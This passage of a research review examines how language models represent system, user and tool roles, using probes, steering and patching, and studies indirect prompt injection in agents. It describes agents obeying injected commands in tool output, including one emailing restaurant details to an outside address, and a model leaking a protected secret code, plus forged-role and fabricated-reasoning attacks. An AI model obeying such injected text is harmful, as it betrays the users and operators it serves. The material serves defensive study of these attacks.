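| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Commenting on the conflict had little to do with respecting the hierarchy. Gemma-3-27B commented most often, yet the system role had almost no effect on its behavior, probably because its chat format has no system role and puts the system text in the user message.

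The researchers call the three models with clearly negative deltas "anti-hierarchy", but condition D merges two messages into one as well as changing the role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that merging messages has a large effect. It tested 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. The first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when they shared a user message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate user messages. A model could therefore have a negative delta even if the system role made no difference. Putting the two instructions in separate user messages would be a better control.

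Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b. Splitting the lines lowered the first study's result for that model by 23 percentage points, so the model's delta of +0.20 may understate the effect of its system role. Laddha and colleagues did not test the Llamas, but they found that when an operator's instruction about tool calls or file writing came first, models followed it over the conflicting instruction less often if it was in the system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. This held in all 26 configurations, but it may be because chat formats also put tool definitions in the system message. For instructions about format, which many of the 41 conflicts resemble, the drop appeared in none of the 26 configurations.

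### What the outcome probes read

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always follows the user. To test whether a model's activations predict which side it will follow, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained outcome probes on equal numbers of system wins and user wins. The table shows the balanced accuracy of each model's best probe and of the earlier baseline, which uses only metadata about each conflict.

| Model | Token the probe reads | Outcome probe | Metadata only |
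|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last of the prompt | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | First of the output | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last of the output | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Only the Llama probe predicts the outcome from the prompt alone. The Qwen probe uses activations from the end of the reply, after the model has followed one instruction or the other.

The metadata baseline may also be too weak. It gives each conflict its own weight, but all 41 share a single weight for direction. If a model always chooses prose over JSON, the system message wins when it asks for prose and loses when it asks for JSON. A shared weight can't capture this because direction may have the opposite effect in another conflict. A baseline with a separate direction weight for each conflict might score well above 0.80 and narrow the 17-point gap.

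The same example shows how an outcome probe differs from a role probe. A probe could predict the winner by detecting which message asked for prose, even though the ranking of the roles had no effect on the reply. An outcome probe is trained on labels taken from the model's behaviour, so it can use anything that helps predict that behaviour, including a choice the model has already made. Such choices can come very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool.

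An outcome probe may also detect the words a model is about to write rather than its decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers, and took activations just before it named a wrong candidate. A small classifier identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The same kind of classifier identified its eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. On exam questions, however, Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate it mentioned.

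At the end of a prompt, the activation must contain whatever the model needs to produce its first word, such as the opening bracket of a JSON reply. The bracket alone doesn't show which message won, because either one may have asked for JSON. But if the system message wins mostly when it asks for prose, the first word helps a probe predict the winner. Reporting accuracy separately for conflicts where the first word shows which message won, such as "Hello" against "Greetings", would show how much the first word contributes to the probe's accuracy.

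A general signal for "the system wins" should also work on new kinds of conflict. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of instruction and tested them on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. When they trained and tested on the same category, it averaged 0.68 and 0.65, far below the results for all conflicts together. Smaller training sets may account for some of the drop. Still, together with the failed transfer between token positions described earlier, these results suggest that the probes rely on many local regularities.

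Probes trained on the same data with three different methods also pointed in very different directions. The methods were the difference between average activations for system wins and user wins, a "mass-mean" version that discounts noisy directions, and logistic regression. On Llama, their balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, respectively. The table gives the average absolute cosine similarity between the probe directions.

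| Methods compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means and mass-mean | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Mass-mean and logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Low cosine similarity between two probe directions doesn't imply separate signals. Suppose system wins and user wins differ by 10 in a noisy coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 in a quiet coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference-of-means direction points almost entirely along the noisy coordinate and classifies about 69% of cases correctly. The mass-mean direction points almost entirely along the quiet coordinate and classifies over 99% correctly. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.10. Many directions can therefore separate the outcomes, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one the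 model uses. This problem also affects attempts to steer Llama.

The Llama result still rules out the explanation that the model follows the wrong instruction because it chooses at random while writing. It does not show whether Llama detected a conflict or encoded which message had authority. To find out, researchers could apply a role probe to the two instructions in the same prompts and check whether it labels them correctly when the model follows the user's instruction.

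### System messages and social cues

Zeng compared conflicts between roles with conflicts between social cues, also on Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 120,000 prompts contains two conflicting instructions about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, one instruction is in the system message and the other is in the user message. In the others, both are in the user message and are attributed to a CEO and an intern, to *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority.

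The outcome probes for the three social conflicts had similar weights, and the system-user probe's weights were nearly orthogonal to them. All four probes used the same method, so the method can't explain the difference. Llama apparently has no common direction for "the higher-ranking side wins".

Zeng also measured how much the words of each instruction contributed, through attention, to the score of the first token of the reply. If $C_A$ is the contribution of the higher-ranking instruction and $C_B$ that of the other, the higher-ranking one has the share

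$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

Zeng counts a conflict as detected when the two contributions have opposite signs.

| | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking instruction has the larger share | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| Contributions have opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Higher-ranking instruction wins, among opposed cases | 10.9% | 71.7% |

By this measure, Llama registers conflicts between roles more often than conflicts between social cues, but it seldom resolves the role conflicts in favour of the system message. Kariyappa and Suh call this kind of error a failure of resolution.

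The measure is crude, however. Zeng counts a win when $S_A$ is positive and the other share is negative. If $C_A$ is −3 and $C_B$ is 1, then $S_A$ is 1.5 and the other share is −0.5, so the higher-ranking instruction wins although its words made the chosen token less likely. The first token of a reply is also weak evidence of the reply's eventual length. The social instructions share one message, and their contribution includes that of extra persuasive words, such as a claim that over 90% of professionals agree.

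Zeng then tried to make Llama treat system messages more like a majority view. The steering vector was the average activation for majority-minority conflicts minus the average for system-user conflicts, taken at layer 12 from the last token of the prompt. For a question about the capital of China, the system message required fewer than 5 words and the user message required at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply, even when the two instructions were swapped. In another pair of prompts, steering increased the use of the word "like" whichever message contained the instruction to use it, and one reply repeated the word 339 times.

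Steering with the vector did not make Llama respect the hierarchy. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but the examples fit about as well with the possibility that the steering damaged the model's output in ways that happened to satisfy one instruction. A random vector of the same length also shortened some replies, and at high strengths the text became incoherent.

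### Agents that name the risk and act anyway

The experiments above use harmless instructions about style, whereas *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* studies agents that read attacks in tool results. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained to detect exposure to these attacks had an AUROC between 0.959 and 0.976 on test sets with attacks, system prompts or applications absent from its training data. A probe trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed had a lower AUROC, between 0.825 and 0.891. Attacks on this model still succeeded 47.2% of the time in the hardest settings.

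The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify Qwen's reasoning and action on each of the 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection.

| Qwen3-8B's response | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention any risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Named the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

Where Qwen mentioned no risk, its written reasoning failed to identify the conflict, even though its activations contained enough information for the probe. On the 298 turns where it named the risk, Qwen may have resolved the conflict wrongly, or resolved it correctly and then failed to produce the right reply. The categories don't distinguish these cases because they don't record whether Qwen had decided to ignore the injected command.

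These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which did not receive the tool result and had to infer what the attacker wanted from Qwen's reasoning and action. An undefended turn also didn't always lead to a successful attack. Of the turns on which Qwen acted safely, 92.9% were in runs where the attack ultimately failed, but safe turns made up only 47.8% of the turns in those runs. If both figures cover all 634 turns, the attack still failed in about 29% of the undefended cases. Text-based measures of recognition can also be badly wrong. Leong withdrew a report that models recognised forged authority and then obeyed it, because the keyword search behind it had mostly matched negated phrases.

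Dong and colleagues call the pattern a "knowledge-action gap", but it's not clear how much knowledge the probe detects. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which hadn't been trained as chat assistants, had AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. The signal therefore doesn't depend on safety training, which is consistent with the earlier suggestion that these probes rely on the wording of attacks.

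To find out what their probes track, Dong and colleagues had each model rate its agreement with 128 statements about its situation, then compared the ratings with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that best matched the scores was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present ranked fourth for Qwen3-8B and 87th for Gemma-4-31B. A model can register that a web page contains a command without registering that the command is an attack or that it has no authority.

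Whenever the probe fired, the researchers inserted a few sentences at the start of Qwen's reasoning, saying that the tool content might contain an injected task and that Qwen must not carry it out. This reduced attack success from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the sentences on every turn worked almost as well (3.6%), so the protection came mainly from the sentences. Using the probe to decide when to insert them disrupted ordinary work less, with 69.1% of clean tasks completed, compared with 54.3% when they were inserted on every turn. The results suggest that Qwen's main weakness in these attacks was failing to reach the right conclusion, since it usually acted safely once its reasoning contained that conclusion.

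### Sound reasoning followed by a violation

Some attacks still succeeded with those sentences in place. In one, the user wanted the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. Qwen restated this task, chose a restaurant and planned to give its details. It then emailed the details to an outside address, as part of the injected task.

Kariyappa and Suh describe a similar failure without an outside attacker. The system message contained a secret code and an instruction not to include it in any reply. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. In its reasoning, the model noted that the code must not appear, but it included the code in the pseudocode. The model had chosen the right instruction but overlooked that its own text broke it, so this doesn't look like a preference for the user over the system. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's remaining failures on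 protected text were refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

Having the model check its draft should help with such slips. Kariyappa and Suh had each model review its own reply for violations and rewrite it if necessary, which reduced violations on conflicts over form by 81% to 99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. They also tested having a parallel copy of the model look for conflicts in the input and add a warning before the main copy replies. This check detected at least 98% of conflicts over form in every model. For conflicts over protected text, it detected 96% with Gemma, 93% with GPT-5.3 and 79% with Claude.

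Detection did not reliably stop attackers who revised their messages after each failure. The input check cut the success of these attacks by 56% on Gemma, by 45% on GPT-5.3, and by less on Claude. But it had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model had an explicit warning in its context and followed the attacker's instructions anyway.

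## Whether the role signal causes the behaviour

gpt-oss-20b obeys injected text more often when the text has a high role score, and two accounts can explain this. Ye and colleagues hold that a forged cue makes the model assign the text to a trusted role, and that the model obeys because of that role. On the other account, the cue raises the role score and separately makes the model more likely to obey, so the two rise together although neither affects the other. Mogford compares the role score on this second account to a thermometer, which shows who has a fever but can't cure anyone by being cooled.

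If perceived role causes obedience, a developer should be able to stop an attack by correcting the perceived role, without changing the text. If it only accompanies obedience, attacks would still work even if the developer made every role score match its tag. Role scores would predict attack success in either case, so the predictions in the earlier experiments can't show which is true.

### The frame as an instrument

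Researchers usually test whether an internal feature causes a behaviour by steering or patching it. Charles Ye, replying to Mogford under the username charlescye, argues that this requires the direction the model itself uses for role, and that a probe doesn't supply it. Ye and his co-authors got some good steering results early on, but these weren't robust and they didn't test much further. They base their causal claim instead on a version of instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't control the cause they want to study.

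Suppose a university wants to know whether tutoring helps students pass an exam. Comparing students who attend with students who don't would be misleading, because keen students are more likely both to attend and to pass. So the university sends invitations to a random half of the students. Of those invited, 60% attend and 58% pass. Of the others, 20% attend and 50% pass. Dividing the difference in passes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of tutoring:

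$$\frac{0.58 - 0.50}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.20$$

Tutoring therefore raised the chance of passing by 20 percentage points among students who attended because of the invitation. This conclusion holds only if the invitation affects exam results through attendance alone, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. If the invitation also listed likely exam questions, some of the extra passes would come from the list.

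In Ye and colleagues' agent experiment, the 212 framings correspond to the invitation, perceived role to attendance, and obeying the command to passing. The command stays the same and only the text around it varies. The researchers drew the framings at random, so neither the web page nor the task could have influenced which framing an attack received. They cannot observe perceived role directly, so they use Userness as a proxy.

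Ye then argues by elimination. If Userness and success are correlated, either perceived role causes success, success causes perceived role, or a third factor causes both. Success can't cause Userness, because the researchers measure Userness before the model writes anything. A third factor would have to change with the real role tags when the text stays the same, change when the role is falsely stated, and affect whether the model obeys. Ye argues that any realistic factor like this is role identity or a component of it.

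### Whether the frame has another route

In this argument, Ye looks for a single factor that meets all three conditions, but a framing can change several things at once. Suppose a framing that names the user strengthens two features, one that the probe reads and another that makes the model obey. Userness would then predict success very well, yet changing the feature it measures would have no effect. Neither feature meets all three conditions, so Ye's elimination does not cover this case.

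There are two plausible candidates for the second feature. Imitation chat markup may make the command look like a new request, and a framing may make it look addressed to the model, whoever wrote it. Ye could count both as parts of role identity, but if that term covers anything that makes text look like an instruction, the claim that role confusion causes prompt injection becomes much weaker.

Ye and colleagues' regression gives some reason to doubt the exclusion restriction. At equal Userness, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high for framings that name the user as for those that name a tool ($e^{0.84+0.64}$). The named role would make no difference if framings worked only through perceived role and Userness measured it perfectly. Framing may affect obedience by a second route, or Userness may measure perceived role imperfectly, which fits Ye's description of the probe directions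 as downstream measurements. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

It uses all the variation in Userness, including whatever comes from the surrounding web page. It is therefore also not an instrumental-variable estimate, which would use only the variation that comes from the randomly drawn framings.

Using many framings makes the assumption partly testable. Suppose two framings each raise Userness from 0.2 to 0.6, but one raises success by 20 points and the other by 50. Then at least one framing also affects success by a route other than perceived role, Userness misses part of the perceived role, or the relationship between role and obedience differs between the framings. Economists call this an overidentification test. The published data are too sparse for a convincing test, and it would not detect a second route whose strength rises in step with Userness.

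Edelman and colleagues provide a behavioural check that doesn't use probes. They gave six models tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent environments. In one condition, a request came from the real user. In the other, the same request arrived in tool output with forged signs that it came from the user. If a model fully mistakes the forgery for a user message, its rates of compliance and refusal should each be similar in both conditions.

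| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when forged in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |

The rates are close in four of the six models, as the perceived-role account predicts. But a model could have similar rates in the two conditions while refusing different tasks in each. The case for mistaken identity would be stronger if the model accepted and refused the same tasks in both.

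Ye accepts that a confound is harder to rule out for fabricated reasoning, because rewriting the text in plainer language changes many things at once.

### Mogford's steering and patching

After replicating the main effects on gpt-oss-20b, Mogford intervened on the activations for 16 harmful requests. As in Ye and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, each request came with fabricated reasoning in two versions, styled and plain, that made the same argument. The styled version succeeded 75% of the time and the plain version 25%.

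Steering can help test whether the role signal causes the behaviour or only accompanies it, because it leaves the text unchanged. Mogford added the probe's "reasoning" direction to the activations, both where the probe is applied and in the residual stream passed to later layers. At first the result favoured the second explanation. When the plain and styled versions both had a CoTness of about 0.93, the plain one succeeded 25% of the time and the styled one 75%. A vector for the user role also changed CoTness without changing behaviour, while a random vector changed neither.

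A null result like this is informative only if the steering could change behaviour. As a positive control, Mogford built a direction from the difference between successful and refused attempts. Steering the plain version towards success instead lowered its success rate from 25% to 19%. Steering the styled version towards refusal lowered its success rate from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, these are changes of one and two cases. Mogford concluded that the steering had not been shown to affect the decision and withdrew the claim that role did not cause the behaviour.

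Patching had a stronger effect. When Mogford replaced the activations for the styled argument with those for the plain one at layers 8, 12 and 16, success fell from 75% to 25% and the replies stayed coherent, but a random change of the same size reduced success just as much. The part of the difference within the probe's role directions was too small to have an effect by itself, so Mogford amplified it and compared it with an equally amplified change in four random dimensions. The two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.6), although with 16 requests the test could detect only a large difference.

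Mogford considers the causal question unresolved but takes two of the replication's earlier findings as hints that the role signal accompanies the behaviour without causing it. About 95% of the difference between styled and plain text lies outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness stops predicting success once style is held fixed.

Neither clue is strong. Most of the difference between two wordings of an argument may not affect obedience, so the model could be responding to the remaining 5%. If the percentages refer to squared length, 5% is also far more than the roughly 0.14% that four random dimensions out of 2,880 would contain.

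On the second clue, Ye replies that CoTness varies too little within one style to predict much. The styled requests also included only 12 successes and four failures. With a sample that small, chance alone would produce AUROCs from about 0.16 to 0.84, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate relationship.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, also found that a random change worked as well as the intended one, but only for some attacks. They replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with the average from runs in which the model had resisted an attack. For attacks in the user's message, on prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the replacement raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%. The average from obedient runs left it at 54%, and a random vector of matching size lowered it to 15%. For commands hidden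 in retrieved documents, replacing the activation stopped the attack in 43.3% of cases, and so did a random vector.

### Steering from tool to user

Participants in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme supported by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, then tried steering on the other kind of attack. Their agent, also running on gpt-oss-20b, had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command. They made two versions of the page, one with a framing that named the user and one with a framing that named a tool. At layer 11, they averaged the activations for the command's own tokens in each version and subtracted:

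$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{user framing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{tool framing}}$$

Adding this vector to the tool-framed version raised success steadily from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the user-framed version lowered success to nearly 0%. Userness, measured by a probe at layer 14, changed in the intended direction. Each strength had 50 trials, plus 20 with a random vector as a control. A rate of 80% in 50 trials has a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, so the rise is much too large to be chance.

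The increase in successful attacks is better evidence of causation than the decrease. Mogford's patching showed that almost any large disturbance can stop an attack, since a damaged computation is less likely to complete a multi-step task. It's much harder to see how damage would make an agent carry out a hidden command it otherwise ignores.

The experiment also shows that something in the model's representation of the command is enough to change what the agent does. The vector came from the command's tokens alone and changed the outcome while the framing stayed the same. This rules out the alternative that the framing affected obedience only through later tokens attending directly to it, without changing how the model represents the command.

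It's less clear that the steering vector raises attack success by changing the role signal. The vector contains every average difference between the command's activations under the two framings, including traces of the particular markup and any sign that a new message had begun. The attack also succeeded more often under one framing than the other, so the vector is close to the average difference between successful and failed attacks. We would expect such a vector to raise success whether or not role is the cause. High Userness after steering doesn't help settle this, because the vector came from framings already known to change Userness.

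Researchers could build a less confounded vector from Ye and colleagues' neutral passages by taking the average activation in real user tags minus the average in real tool tags. These passages contain no command, imitation markup or attack outcome. If adding this vector to a hidden command raised attack success as much as the CAMBRIA vector did, the explanation would almost have to involve role. Researchers could also split the CAMBRIA vector into the part along the probe's role directions and the part outside them, then steer with each part scaled to the same length.

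To explain why its result differs from Mogford's, the CAMBRIA team suggests that probe directions are designed to predict rather than to change behaviour, and that style may be too complex for a single direction. The first point can't be the whole explanation, because Mogford's positive control was built from behaviour and still failed. The difference in attacks may matter more. Mogford's requests were harmful in themselves, so the model had a reason to refuse them whoever was asking, while the CAMBRIA agent mainly had to decide whether a command was part of its job.

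### Role directions in other models

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compares role with behaviour on more than one model and describes a defence that subtracts a vector from every token of tool output. The vector comes from pairs of cases in which the model follows or resists an injected instruction, so it represents behaviour rather than role. It had to lower attack success when subtracted and raise it when added, while the model kept working normally. In the controls, random vectors of the same size never raised attack success.

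On gpt-oss-20b, this behavioural direction overlaps substantially with the direction from tool to user, and steering along the role direction alone changes attack success. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering along the role direction at a matched strength has no effect, although steering along the behavioural direction does. The evidence that role has a causal effect may therefore be specific to gpt-oss-20b, which both Mogford and the CAMBRIA team used.

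In Russinovich's readings on gpt-oss-20b, the injected text scored as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it in 96% of samples. Yet successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers tested. Differences in Userness can apparently matter even when the injected text doesn't look like a user message overall. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Userness didn't predict whether attacks succeeded.

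In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a related distinction on Qwen-2.5-7B. They use "role" to mean whether the user wants the model to carry out a piece of text or only process it, as when the user asks for a summary of an email that contains a command. A probe distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924, even when they reversed the link between role and quotation marks between training and testing.

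They then patched only the component along the role direction $d$, a vector of length 1. If $h$ is the activation in one run and $h^D$ the activation in another, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h^D - h)\big)$$

One run contained a weather request and the other a calculation request. Patching this single component never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Patching everything except this component changed it in only 4% to 7% of cases.

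This is weaker causal evidence than it looks, because both runs contain real requests that the model should carry out. The requests have the same role, so a coordinate that encoded only role would have nearly the same value in each run, and exchanging it would do nothing. By layer 18, the direction must therefore also carry information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction, not the effect of a difference in role.

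Subtracting the role direction reduced the success rate of simpler attacks that the researchers constructed from 46% to 26%, but it did much less against attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. There, the success rate stayed near the original 34.6%, while subtracting a direction computed from successful and resisted attacks lowered it to 21.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 32.5% to 31.6% with the role direction and to 19.5% with the other direction. Yet in a separate test on AgentDojo attacks, the same kind of role direction had distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of up to 0.835.

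### Directions that read well and directions that steer

Conflicts between system and user messages show a similar mismatch. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used outcome probes to steer Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always follows the user. The probes covered four of their 41 conflicts: JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and "Hello" against "Greetings". They trained a logistic regression at layer 12 for each of the four and averaged the resulting directions. Each setting produced 768 replies, and they excluded broken ones from the count. In one setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops.

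| Direction added | System-prompt adherence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Each conflict's own probe, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Best-separating direction (mass-mean) | 0.156 |

The mass-mean direction was best at separating cases where the model followed the system message from cases where it followed the user message, but steering with it barely raised adherence and introduced refusals and repetition. Steering has to change something that later layers respond to, whereas a probe can use any difference it can detect reliably.

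A direction can predict the role accurately without much affecting the reply, as the earlier example with a noisy and a quiet coordinate shows. The mass-mean direction lies almost entirely along the quiet coordinate, so a step of length 10 along it changes the noisy coordinate by only about 0.04. If later layers depend only on the noisy coordinate, that step has almost no effect on the reply.

Russinovich found the same mismatch with a direction for "prohibition". The direction separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering with it barely changed the attack success rate (0.299 with steering, 0.303 without). Mogford's weak results from steering with the probe's direction are therefore poor evidence that gpt-oss-20b ignores role.

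Effective steering can also mislead researchers about what the vector represents. With the averaged direction, Llama followed the system message 85% of the time when the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON. When the instructions were swapped, adherence to the system message stayed near zero. A vector that made Llama prefer plain English would produce both results. Steering also worked in only one arrangement of the tense conflict, and the automatic check sometimes accepted future tense as present.

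A fixed preference can't explain the results for lists and opening words, however, because adherence exceeded 65% in both arrangements. Unlike Zeng's vector for the same model, which worked regardless of role, this one must have made Llama more responsive to which message an instruction came from. But the researchers built it from the same four conflicts they tested it on, and compared it with other probe directions instead of random ones. Testing it on the other 37 conflicts would show whether it makes Llama favour the system message in general. Role scores recorded during the same runs could show whether it changes how Llama reads the two messages or only which instruction Llama follows.
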